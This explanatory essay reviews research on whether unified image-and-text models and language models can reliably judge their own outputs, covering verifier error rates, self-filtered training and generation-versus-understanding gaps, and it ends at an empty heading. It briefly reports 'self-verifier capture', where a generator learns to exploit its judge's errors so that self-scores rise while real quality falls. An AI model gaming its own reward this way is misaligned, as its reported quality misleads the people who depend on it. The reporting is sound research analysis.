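# Can a Model's Own Understanding Reliably Supervise What It Generates?

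## How a model can check its own output

A unified multimodal model, or unified model, is a single AI model that both makes images from text and answers questions about images, so its developers can ask it to judge its own pictures. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical example. The prompt was "three kites", and the model drew four. Given this picture and the prompt, the model wrote that the image showed four kites, then wrote an instruction for an image with three. The first edit was still wrong, and the second had two kites by the model's own count. The third passed GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to test whether generated images contain what the prompt asked for.

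Self-verification means a model judging whether its own output is correct or matches the request. The model judged well here, rejecting the same three images that GenEval failed. It could have accepted the four kites as three, or "corrected" a picture that already had three. The value of self-verification depends on how often each mistake happens. The same paper shows two failures that the model's reflection caused.

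The simplest check is a single yes-or-no question. In *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the model an image it has generated and ask "Does this image describe", followed by the prompt. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0.

### What the two halves share

Whether the judge in such a set-up is really a second opinion depends on how the model is built. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which encoders turn text and images into internal vectors, a common backbone combines them, and decoders turn the result back into text or pixels. The understanding half is the route from image to text, and the generating half is the route from text to image. The two halves may or may not share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal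 Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common designs, which differ a good deal in how much the halves overlap.

One design treats pictures as a kind of text. A tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, and a language model predicts those codes as it predicts words. Chameleon and Emu3 work this way. The halves share the whole language model, so the weights that produced the codes for a fourth kite also produce the "yes" or "no" about it. Even so, they need not take in images by the same route. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGen*, gave their model one encoder for answering questions, which keeps continuous features and so more spatial detail, and another for drawing, which deals in discrete codes. (UniGen also fills in its image codes in parallel over a number of steps, where a language model would write them one after another.)

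In the second design, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) generates text by predicting the next word and images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Some models of this kind use one set of weights for everything, but BAGEL, built by Deng and colleagues, has two complete sets of transformer weights, one for text and input images and the other for the image being generated. It also has two separate image encoders. The two parts of the model share hardly any weights, but they share a context through self-attention, which lets each element of the input draw on the others at every layer. In a test on a smaller model, Deng and colleagues found that this separation lowered the training error, most clearly for image generation, which they took as a sign that the two tasks may push the weights toward different values.

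The third design connects a language model to a separate image generator. In *OmniGen2* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an existing vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, processes the prompt and passes its internal vectors to a diffusion model that started from random weights. The vision-language model stayed frozen for most of the training. When such a system judges its own picture, the judge is therefore close to an ordinary vision-language model that did not generate the picture. But the same network processes the prompt for both generation and judging, so an error in interpreting the prompt could affect both.

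Other papers classify these models differently. *Argus-Unified* (2026) calls the arrangement with a separate generator loosely coupled rather than fully unified, and adds a category for models that use diffusion for both text and images. *UniRect-CoT* (2026) groups models that combine a language model with diffusion by whether the two parts run in series, run in parallel with shared intermediate features, or sit in one backbone. For self-verification, the category matters less than how dependent the judge and generator are on each other. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats this dependence as the factor that determines how reliable such checks are. The most independent judge is an external one, a human or machine scorer that shares no trainable weights with the generator.

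### Three uses, in rising order of difficulty

The least demanding use is choosing among samples. The model generates several images for one prompt, scores them and keeps the best; UniGen, for instance, generates 20 and keeps four. The scores only have to rank better images above worse ones for the same prompt, so it does no harm if they are all too high. A mistake results in one bad pick and doesn't change the generator. The images have to differ, because choosing among them can't help if the generator returns the same picture every time.

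Revising an output requires more of the judge, which has to find the fault, write an instruction that the generating half can carry out, and recognise when to stop. Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a better image. In one case from *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (2026), the prompt asked for three lemons and the image had five. The model diagnosed the error correctly and gave a sensible instruction (remove the two lemons on the far right), but the repair failed, which the paper attributes to the limits of the image editor. False alarms also do more harm in revision. A judge that wrongly rejects a good image while choosing among 20 loses one candidate, but in revision the same mistake triggers an edit that may spoil the image.

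The third use is training, where the model's judgment of its outputs becomes a self-reward, a signal used to update its weights. The simple version filters the training images. Han and colleagues have the model generate several images per prompt, ask their yes-or-no question about each, and train the generating half on the images that pass. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, did the same with BAGEL on prompts that express a number as arithmetic, such as a request for 3 − 2 erasers. *LatentUM* (2026) uses a finer signal. It splits "five black teddy bears" into multiple-choice questions about count, colour and existence, and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the right answers. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7 but give a reward of about 0.24, so one failed requirement is enough to make the reward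 low.

Training demands the most from a judge because the generator moves towards whatever the judge scores highly. Occasional random errors matter little, but the generator learns to exploit consistent ones, such as counting overlapping kites as one. The judge also has to stay accurate on kinds of image that did not exist when it was tested, and if the generator and judge share weights, updating the generator can also change the judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) documents the resulting failure, in which the model's own score rises while outside measures of quality fall. The survey of self-evolving agents therefore distinguishes between evaluations that test a scorer on fixed outputs, on outputs optimised against it, and across retraining of the scorer. Good results on fixed outputs are weak evidence that a scorer will do well in the other two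 conditions.

### Is checking easier than producing?

All three uses rest on the hope that a model judges better than it produces. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states the intuition that verification is easier than generation but does not argue for it. Sudoku shows where the intuition comes from. Filling in the grid takes search and backtracking, but checking a full grid only requires reading each row, column and box for repeats. Someone who fails nine puzzles out of ten could still check every solution perfectly. The difference in difficulty appears even larger for images, since the generator has to get every region right and the judge only has to return one word.

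The Sudoku check is easy, however, because it is a short procedure that needs none of the solver's skill. There is no such procedure for "are there three kites?". The judge has to find the kites and count them, and these models count poorly both when generating images and when reading them. *RealUnify* (2025) lists the wrong number of objects among the common faults of images from unified models. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports only modest accuracy for the best model it tested, with particular difficulty when object types are mixed. *CountVideoBench* (October 2026) continues to treat counting as a documented weakness, including on still images. It traces the problem to image encoders trained on captioned pictures, which teach almost nothing about number. Generators trained on captions that rarely mention quantity presumably learn little about it too.

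Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, gave the same counting task to the understanding and generating halves of several models. The model receives an image with, for example, three ducks and two birds, and has to swap the quantities, answering either in words ("two ducks and three birds") or with a new image. BAGEL was right 17.0% of the time in words and 8.4% in images. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 25% and 10%, while OneCAT, a smaller model, scored 9.0% and 9.75%, so its understanding half had no lead. On questions of world knowledge, BAGEL scored 88% in words and 59% in images. The counting scores do not translate directly into a judge's error rate, because the task requires two correct counts and a swap, whereas a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. They do suggest that checking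 has only a small advantage over generating when the task is counting, and that the understanding half can outperform the generating half and still be wrong most of the time.

Two findings are more encouraging. *GroundCount* (2026) found that counting was the weakest task for small vision-language models in standard conditions, but that their counting accuracy rose to between 79.8% and 87.9% on AI-generated images, which are what a self-verifier looks at. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to count black stones on Go boards, using images with at most 49 stones. Above 49, its stated counts were never right, but a linear probe, a very simple classifier fitted to the model's image features, recovered the true number up to 120. The model was also right more than 70% of the time on boards with 50 to 99 stones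 when asked whether a board held as many stones as a written list held characters. The paper traced the failures of Qwen3-VL-32B, a large commercial-scale model, mainly to the same last step of turning a quantity into a number word, though the larger model's perception was somewhat noisier. A model that gives the wrong verdict may therefore still contain the information needed for a correct one, and the wording of the question could make a real difference.

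### Measuring a judge

Whether checking is easier in a given case is an empirical matter, and it takes at least two numbers to describe a judge. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong outputs that it passes as right. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of right outputs that it marks as wrong. If a share *p* of all outputs is right, then

share of accepted outputs that are right = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

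verifier gain = share of accepted outputs that are right − p

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 language models, introduces verifier gain, the improvement from resampling until the judge accepts an answer, with no limit on the number of tries. The gain should be smaller in a real system, where the number of tries is limited.

Suppose 60% of a model's images are right and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones. The table shows the results for 100 images with two such judges, which differ only in how many wrong images they accept.

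| | Accepts 71% of wrong images | Accepts 20% of wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| Right images accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong images accepted | 28.4 | 8 |
| Share of accepted images that are right | 65.5% | 87.1% |
| Verifier gain | 5.5 points | 27.1 points |
| Images drawn per accepted image | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Both judges look equally good to someone who checks only how they treat correct images. A little algebra shows what separates them:

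verifier gain = p(1 − p)(1 − r − a) / (share of all outputs accepted)

The gain is positive only if the judge accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero, although 60% of its verdicts would be correct here. The difficulty of the prompts also matters. If only 10% of the images were right and the better judge in the table kept the same error rates, two thirds of the images it accepted would be wrong.

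Verifier gain can overstate a judge's ability when it is calculated across many prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for one cat, which the model nearly always draws correctly, and half ask for nine kites, which it nearly always gets wrong. A judge that accepted every cat picture and rejected almost every kite picture, regardless of what the pictures showed, would earn a large gain but be useless for picking the best of 20 attempts at nine kites.

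The generation-verification gap, which Song and colleagues define, avoids this because it compares outputs within each prompt:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here *f* is the generator, *g* is the verifier, and *J* is the average quality of the outputs over all prompts. Filtering can mean discarding outputs with low scores or giving more weight to those with high scores. In self-verification, *f* and *g* are the same model. The gap equals the verifier gain when there is a single prompt, each output is either right or wrong, and the verifier answers yes or no. The gap is guaranteed to be positive if, for every prompt, the weight an output gets from the verifier's score is positively correlated with its true quality, across the outputs the generator produces. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible.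 In the example, where the generator is 40 points short of a perfect score, the weaker verifier closes about 14% of that distance and the stronger one 68%.

A claim that a model reliably supervises itself is therefore informative only if it comes with a specific use and an error rate. For example, the judge that accepts 71% of wrong images helps slightly when used to choose among samples. In a revision loop, it would end the process at the first check for about seven in ten wrong images and send one in ten right images for an unnecessary edit. As a training filter, it would produce a set in which about 34% of the examples were wrong, not far below the 40% without a filter.

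Researchers disagree about which error rates to expect. Han and colleagues hold that unified models understand better than they generate, so the understanding half can catch the generating half's mistakes and help train it. An opposing view is that models generate better than they understand, and can produce good outputs that they cannot reliably assess. A third view is that a checker repeats its own generator's errors. Lu and colleagues found this among language models, where stronger solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

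## The view that understanding is ahead and can teach generation

Many researchers who build unified models start from the belief that these models understand images better than they generate them. In 2025 *HermesFlow* presented this as a newly discovered and common pattern, and it soon became a standard premise. In *UniCorn*, Fang, Han and colleagues call the pattern "conduction aphasia", after a disorder in which people understand speech but have trouble repeating it. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* has one model act as both teacher and student. *IMUG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that mix text and images, cites stronger understanding as its reason for having a model check and redraw its own pictures. If the belief is right, developers can improve a model's images without human labels or a second model.

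Han and colleagues tested the belief on several models before building on it, so their paper is the best place to examine it. An earlier version, *Self-Contradiction as Self-Improvement* (2025), contains some of the more detailed results.

### How often a model rejects its own images

For each prompt, the model generates one image and answers the yes-or-no question from the previous section. The non-unification score is the share of prompts for which it answers no:

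non-unification score = images the model rejects / images the model generates

The score would be zero if a model's understanding always agreed with its generation. Han and colleagues measured it for six models, including Janus-Pro, Show-o and VILA-U, on nine subtasks at three levels of difficulty. VILA-U had the highest score, 58.47%, meaning it rejected more than half of the images it had just made. In the earlier version, Janus-Pro's scores ranged from about 10% to 43% and were highest on prompts about texture. Commercial systems also contradict themselves. The paper opens with examples in which ChatGPT o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated images that depend on an unstated physical principle, then judged those images incorrect.

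When a model rejects an image, either the image or the judgment may be wrong. To tell which, Han and colleagues gave the rejected images to Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a much larger vision-language model. They counted a case as weak generation if Qwen also rejected the image and as weak understanding if Qwen accepted it. They also used human checks. For Janus-Pro, more than 85% of the rejections were classified as weak generation. Biology was an exception, where nearly all the rejections by Janus-Pro and VILA-U were mistaken. However, Janus-Pro rejected only 5% of its biology images, so its result there is based on few cases.

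Han and colleagues conclude that a model's two halves disagree mainly because the generating half draws badly, and that the understanding half is good enough to correct it.

### Training on the images that pass

Han and colleagues train the model by applying the filter described in the previous section to several candidate images per prompt. The training set includes only prompts for which the model accepted some candidates and rejected others.

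They then update the system's core language model with either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the accepted images. DPO uses pairs of images for the same prompt and makes the accepted image more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods leave the image encoder fixed. Partway through training, the improved model generates and judges new candidates for the prompts that were unusable at the start. Any prompt that now has mixed verdicts joins the training set. In the later version, this step added 1,091 examples to Janus-Pro's original 2,265 for supervised fine-tuning.

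The table shows Janus-Pro's average results on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about colours, shapes, textures and the relations between objects. The benchmark's generation scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages of correct images.

| Janus-Pro-7B | Generation score | Non-unification score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.21 | 26.22% |
| DPO on its own verdicts | 35.44 | 25.97% |
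| Fine-tuning on images it accepted | 43.29 | 16.98% |
| The same, with a return to unused prompts | 44.18 | 16.92% |
| Fine-tuning on images chosen with Qwen | 44.78 | 16.64% |

The paper's largest gains in generation and unification were on the colour subtask, where fine-tuning raised the generation score from 53.22 to 73.41 and lowered the non-unification score from 27.33% to 10.85%. Gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. Janus-Pro's average rose from 79.36% to at most 80.87% on GenEval, and from 24.49 to 25.18 on a set of science prompts.

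The comparison with Qwen is the best evidence in the paper that the model can teach itself. Using Qwen as the filter raised the average generation score by 9.6 points, and using Janus-Pro's own verdicts raised it by 8.1. Janus-Pro has a tenth of Qwen's parameters but did nearly as well, at least on these prompts. Han and colleagues also found larger gains on subtasks where the model had rejected more of its images, such as texture. They attribute this to the training set, because those subtasks supply more of the mixed prompts.

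### Why the judge changes too

Although the training targets only image generation, it also changes the model's verdicts. To measure this, Han and colleagues have the trained model judge its old images again and calculate the share of changed verdicts that now agree with Qwen's. A result of 50% means no net change. Fine-tuned Janus-Pro averaged 58.39% on T2I-CompBench++, and 61.13% when training also returned to unused prompts. The fine-tuned model also improved slightly on most of five general tests of image understanding. The largest gain was on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, where accuracy rose from 32.86% to 35.24%.

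Han and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that the two halves share. Write π(x | y) for the probability that the generating half produces image x from prompt y, and π(y | x) for the probability that the understanding half gives to prompt y when it sees image x. The theory assumes that all prompts are equally likely and that the second probability follows from the first by Bayes' rule:

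π(y | x) = π(x | y) / Σ π(x | y′)

The sum runs over all prompts y′. If ΔG is the change in log π(x | y) after one training step, and ΔU is the change in log π(y | x), then

ΔU = ΔG − Δ log Σ π(x | y′)

Suppose the model used to draw four kites when asked for three, and training makes that picture less likely, so ΔG is negative. If the training examples resemble "three kites" much more than they resemble other prompts, the probability of the picture under those other prompts hardly changes. The sum then falls by a smaller proportion than π(x | y), so ΔU is also negative, and the understanding half becomes less likely to accept four kites as three.

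Some of the evidence fits this account. About 80% of the improved verdicts were on wrong images that the model had previously accepted, and the prompts for these images tended to have close matches in the training set. A more direct test in the earlier version used prompts for which training had turned a wrong image into a right one. The understanding half moved in the predicted direction in about 60% of these cases, a modest result if chance would give about 50%.

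The improvement in judgment was also small where the paper gives a full breakdown. On prompts about 3D spatial relations, the percentages for supervised fine-tuning correspond to 28 changed verdicts among 300 images. Fifteen changed from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong, a net gain of two correct verdicts. The model newly rejected 20 images, 7 of which were right, and newly accepted only 8. Much of the change seems to come from the judge becoming stricter.

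In *UniMore*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a similar side effect in BAGEL. They trained it only to generate parts of images from short phrases, and its score on MMStar, a test of visual question answering, rose from 63.20 to 68.73. But training BAGEL only on captions raised the score to 68.27, so the effect may have little to do with generation.

The Bayes assumption creates a problem for the view it is meant to support, because it makes the understanding half repeat the generating half's mistakes. If the generating half is more likely to draw a given picture of four kites when asked for "three kites" than when asked for "four kites", the formula makes the understanding half rate "three kites" as the better description of that picture. An understanding half that followed the formula exactly would have no information about kites that the generating half lacks. Real understanding halves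 also learn from captions and from questions about images, so the formula is presumably only partly true of them, but the more closely a model fits it, the less independent its judgments of its own images are.

### The wrong images that pass

Knowing that most of a judge's rejections are right isn't enough to conclude that it can teach, because it may also accept faulty images. Suppose a model makes 50 faulty images, rejects 20 of them, and rejects no good ones. If Qwen agrees with all 20 rejections, the attribution measure is 100% weak generation, even though the model accepted 30 faulty images, a false acceptance rate of 60%. The measure would also be 100% if the model had rejected one faulty image and accepted the other 49.

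The notation from the previous section makes the problem more precise. With *p* for the share of images that are right, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate,

non-unification score = pr + (1 − p)(1 − a)

share of rejections that are right = (1 − p)(1 − a) / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Neither quantity determines *a* unless *p* is known. The second also depends heavily on how often the generator is wrong. If 85% of a model's images were wrong, a judge that decided at random would be right in 85% of its rejections.

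The non-unification score is also ambiguous, because a low score can come from a good generator or from a judge that accepts almost everything. Show-o rejected only 0.95% of its images on T2I-CompBench++, against 26.22% for Janus-Pro, and so looks far more unified. The score can even improve while the model gets worse. When Han and colleagues trained a small version of Janus-Pro to produce the same corrupted image for every prompt, its generation and understanding both deteriorated, but its non-unification score fell.

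The paper reports no false acceptance rate, but its GenEval results put a lower limit on it. GenEval gives the share of images that are right, and the non-unification score gives the share that the model rejects. For Janus-Pro's counting images, these were 61.5% and 2.5%. Even if every rejected image was wrong, another 36% of the images were wrong but accepted, which is 94% of all the wrong ones. Any mistaken rejection would make that figure higher. Assuming that every rejected image was wrong also gives an upper limit on the verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only the accepted images.

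| Model and GenEval task | Images right | Images rejected | Wrong images that pass, at least | Verifier gain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, counting | 61.5% | 2.5% | 94% | 1.6 points |
| Janus-Pro, position | 75% | 5% | 80% | 3.9 points |
| Janus-Pro, colours of two objects | 71% | 20% | 31% | 17.8 points |
| Show-o, counting | 76.25% | 2.5% | 89% | 2.0 points |
| Show-o, position | 28% | 2% | 97% | 0.6 points |
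| Show-o, colours of two objects | 53% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

These limits assume that both figures describe the same images and that GenEval's object detector is right. The detector makes mistakes, and each task seems to have only 80 to 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. But these problems can't easily explain the broad pattern. Show-o accepted every image in the colour task, although 47% of them were wrong. Janus-Pro may be a useful judge of which object has which colour, but using its verdicts on counting to pick an image could hardly work better than picking one at random.

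On prompts about colour and texture, Janus-Pro rejects many images and the training gains are large, as one would expect if its verdicts were responsible for the improvement. Show-o's results are harder to explain. Its judge passed at least 97% of the incorrect images for position prompts, but fine-tuning still raised its position score from 28% to 37%, and the return to unused prompts raised it to 44%. Its counting score fell from 76.25% to 61.25% after fine-tuning, and was 67.5% with the return to unused prompts. Further training on the model's own images may change its scores whether or not the judge detects any errors. Training on an unfiltered sample of the same size would separate this effect from the effect of the judge's filtering.

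Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't determine why a model accepts every candidate for a prompt. The prompt may be easy, or the errors may be too hard for the understanding half to detect. The filter sets the prompt aside in both cases, so a lenient judge leaves little to train on. This probably explains why Show-o started with 226 training examples and Janus-Pro with 2,265. Returning to the unused prompts helps only if the judge has improved since then.

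### What BAGEL can see in its own images

A judge that accepts too much may still have the information it needs. Bai and colleagues looked for lost detail in both halves of BAGEL. To test the generating half, they generated four images for each of 100 GenEval prompts, each naming two objects in different colours. Both objects appeared in 88.50% of the images, but both colours were right in only 53.75%. For instance, when asked for pink broccoli and a red sink, BAGEL drew both but left the broccoli green.

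The understanding half also loses detail when it describes images freely. Bai and colleagues had BAGEL caption 500 images from DOCCI, a dataset with long human descriptions, and used a language model to check which facts the captions contained. They included 56.95% of the facts about which objects were present, but only 28.22% of the facts about details. For a picture of three rocks with googly eyes, BAGEL gave the position of each rock but left out the rough, grey and black surface of the largest. Bai and colleagues point out that leaving out a colour is different from failing to see it. But if a model checked its own image by captioning it and comparing the caption with the prompt, the caption would lack many of the details the model was supposed to check.

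BAGEL did much better when the questions were specific. In a further test, Bai and colleagues showed it images it had generated of coloured objects and asked for the colour of each object separately. Each question came in a fresh context, without the original prompt or the requested colour. Among the images in which at least one colour differed from the request, BAGEL named both colours correctly in 66.67%.

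This is good evidence that understanding can be ahead of generation. In all of those images, comparing BAGEL's two answers with the prompt would expose the error. A checker that made this comparison would wrongly accept at most a third of the colour failures, and probably fewer, since a wrongly named colour can still differ from the requested one. But the result depends on reference colours supplied by another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, and covers only images in which both objects had a definite colour. It also gives no false rejection rate, because it excludes the images that BAGEL generated correctly.

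In a pilot study for *AlphaGRPO* (2026), the same model, BAGEL, often said that its image matched the prompt when the image contained obvious errors. When the researchers told it that the image contained mistakes and asked what they were, it diagnosed them much better. That instruction can't simply replace the original question, because a model that expects mistakes may also report them in good images. But together, the two studies suggest that BAGEL's understanding half often has the information to catch an error and still gives the wrong verdict. Han and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question that includes the prompt, which is closer to the kind that BAGEL handled badly.

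## The view that models generate more than they understand

BAGEL's tendency to approve its own faulty images fits an idea from research on earlier systems, that a model may learn to produce things it does not understand. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) named the idea and tested it on text and images. It set out to explain why AI models still made mistakes that few people would make, even though GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney could produce in seconds work that most people could not. One explanation it proposes is that training directly rewards a model for reproducing expert-looking outputs, and rewards understanding only where it helps the model do that.

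### A comparison with people

West and colleagues write g for how well someone generates answers to a task t, and u for how well they understand answers to the same task. Their hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. Suppose a person and a model both write an acceptable summary 80% of the time, and that the person picks the right summary from a list 98% of the time and the model 88%. With a margin of five points, the hypothesis holds. But the model still picks right summaries more often than it writes them. The hypothesis compares a model's understanding with that of an equally skilled person, and it takes for granted that understanding comes first in people. It makes no claim about whether understanding or generation is ahead inside the model.

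The paper measures understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model must pick the correct answer from a set of candidates, on a task where it can also generate its own answer. In interrogative evaluation, it answers questions about something it has generated.

For the selective test on text, West and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and logical inference. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at generating answers but lost to them at selecting answers, and on 7 both models did. Human raters could accept many different written answers, but a selected answer had to match the reference answer. This difference in scoring applies to people and models alike, so it has little effect on the comparison between them, but it makes the scores a poor way to judge whether GPT-4 itself is better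 at generating or selecting.

On XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong options came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when the wrong options contained subtle errors. People were accurate in both conditions. To create the subtle errors, West and colleagues replaced up to two names or other entities in the source text with others of the same type, then had GPT-4 write a response from the altered text. GPT-4 therefore had to choose between a reference summary written by a person and text it had written itself. If there were five or fewer options, 19% would be worse than guessing, which suggests that something drew GPT-4 towards the wrong ones. Style may be part of the reason, since human raters in the same paper often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones for their length and elegance.

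In the interrogative test, GPT-4 might write an article from a one-line summary and then pick the summary that best fit it. West and colleagues used only texts that people had approved, and the models still often made errors. In a smaller set of examples, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that one of them, an architect, had sketched it once. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assume, without testing, that people would do even better on texts they had written themselves.

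In one of the paper's own experiments, West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for text that met strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" third, "beach" seventh and "math" last, and then asked it whether the result obeyed the rules. Contrary to the view that models generate more than they understand, GPT-4 was often better at answering this question than at following the rules.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a reason why the task could determine whether generating or verifying is harder. A generator needs only one correct answer, so its job gets easier when a larger share of the possible answers is correct. A verifier has to classify any answer it receives, including borderline ones. Checking stays easy if a simple rule separates right from wrong, as with "generate an odd number", however many right answers there are. Requests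 for images often have many right answers and no such rule. A generator asked for three kites can draw them large and far apart, but a verifier may also have to judge pictures in which the kites overlap or run off the edge.

### Separate generators and judges for images

No single system in 2023 was among the best at both generating and interpreting images, so West and colleagues paired Midjourney with separate judges. For the selective test, the judges were versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well an image fits a caption. Each judge had to pick which of two images matched the prompt. In an easy pair, the wrong image was a good one for a different prompt. In a hard pair, both images came from the same prompt, but one contained a subtle mistake.

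| Source of prompts | Midjourney succeeds | Best judge, all pairs | Best judge, hard pairs | People, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.00% | 87.50% | 75.00% | 85.71% |
| PaintSkill | 80.41% | 85.41% | 70.83% | 98.61% |
| T2I-CompBench | 71.15% | 88.00% | 76.00% | 94.00% |
| DrawBench | 62.63% | 84.53% | 69.05% | 100% |

The best judge chose correctly less often than people on every set of prompts, which supports the paradox if one accepts the paper's assumption that an average person could not match Midjourney's images. But the judge chose correctly more often than Midjourney drew correctly, so the paradox can hold even when understanding is more accurate than generation. Because the judge and Midjourney are separate systems, the experiment can't show whether either ability is stronger within one model.

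The easy pairs also account for much of the judges' lead over Midjourney. The score for all pairs is the average of the easy and hard scores, and the judges got nearly every easy pair right. Hard pairs are much closer to what a self-verifier faces, because its candidates are all attempts at the same prompt. On hard pairs, the best judge scored between 69% and 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Several weaker judges scored close to chance, and one scored 45.83% on PaintSkill. Midjourney's scores are also generous, since a prompt counts as a success if the best of four images matches it.

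The strongest version of BLIP-2, a vision-language model, correctly answered 85% to 91% of questions about Midjourney's images, depending on the source of the prompts. People correctly answered 96% to 98%. Midjourney's images matched between 52% and 84% of the prompts. Again the judge seems to be ahead of the generator, but the scores aren't directly comparable, because an image fails if one detail is wrong, while the judge is scored on each question separately. If a judge is right on 90% of questions and its errors are independent, it will answer all five questions about a picture correctly only 59% of the time.

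### Choosing among a model's own answers

For self-verification, the useful comparison is between what a model produces and what it would pick from its own attempts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, designed a test that puts the two on the same scale. They sample several answers to a question from one model. The generation score, S_gen, is the score of an answer picked at random. They then show the same answers to the model and ask it to choose the best, and the score of its choice is the discrimination score, S_disc. The result is

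DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

This is the generation-verification gap for a filter that keeps exactly one answer. A value of zero means that the model's choice is no better than a random pick, not that the model understands as well as it generates.

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models on school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions. By their count, discrimination scores showed no statistically significant improvement over generation scores in 54 of 56 comparisons. The table gives some of the results as percentages, with the generation score first and the discrimination score second.

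| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 → 22.1 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 31.3 → 36.1 |

The weaker models provide better evidence for the paper's hypothesis that models are not reliably better at choosing than at generating. Llama 2 70B Chat got more than half of the mathematics problems wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve, but its choices lowered its score. Llama 2 7B lost 17 points on TriviaQA. Ignorance alone would not explain this, because a model that chose blindly would score about the same as a random pick. The scoring rule may have contributed, since a reply that named no valid option was scored as the worst candidate.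 But such replies often made up less than 5% of the total, so unless Llama 2 7B was an exception, it must have tended to prefer its wrong answers.

The evidence for the stronger models is less clear than "54 of 56" suggests. Choosing improved performance in 14 of the 15 comparisons that involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the two versions of Llama 3 70B. Few of these gains are individually significant, but chance would rarely produce so many in the same direction. Strong models also had less to gain. GPT-4 Turbo got only 6.4% of the mathematics problems wrong, and choosing cannot help when every sampled answer is wrong. Its gain of 0.7 points was at least a tenth of what a perfect judge could have achieved.

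Jiang and colleagues tested whether the way they posed the choice affected their results. They doubled and tripled the number of worked examples in the prompt, added written reasoning to the examples, reordered the candidates, and had the model score each answer separately. None of these changes made much difference. The type of model mattered more. On TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, whose early training included restoring missing spans of text, gained between 4 and 6 points from choosing. Jiang and colleagues therefore suspect that ordinary next-word training favours generation, but they advise caution because the Flan models' training differed in other ways too.

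Changing the wrong answers did reverse the result. On TriviaQA, Jiang and colleagues replaced them with right answers to other questions, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided them by 100. Choosing then beat generating by a wide margin on TriviaQA and also improved on GSM8K. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with news summaries, as did CLIP with images. Choosing is easy when the wrong options are unrelated to the task and hard when they are near misses. A model that checks its own work mostly faces near misses, because its wrong answers are ones to which it assigned enough probability to produce them.

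The test is also stricter than some uses of self-verification. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model that trains on pairs of its own outputs only has to rank a clearly better one above a clearly worse one, without identifying the best of the set. In their experiments, having models revise their outputs worked little better than having them choose among them. They repeated an earlier study in which models criticise and rewrite their own text, and found that the models preferred the rewritten version only about 54% of the time. In one task, which was to write a sentence containing certain keywords, scores rose because the sentences kept getting longer, often regardless of the feedback.

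### Stronger reasoners

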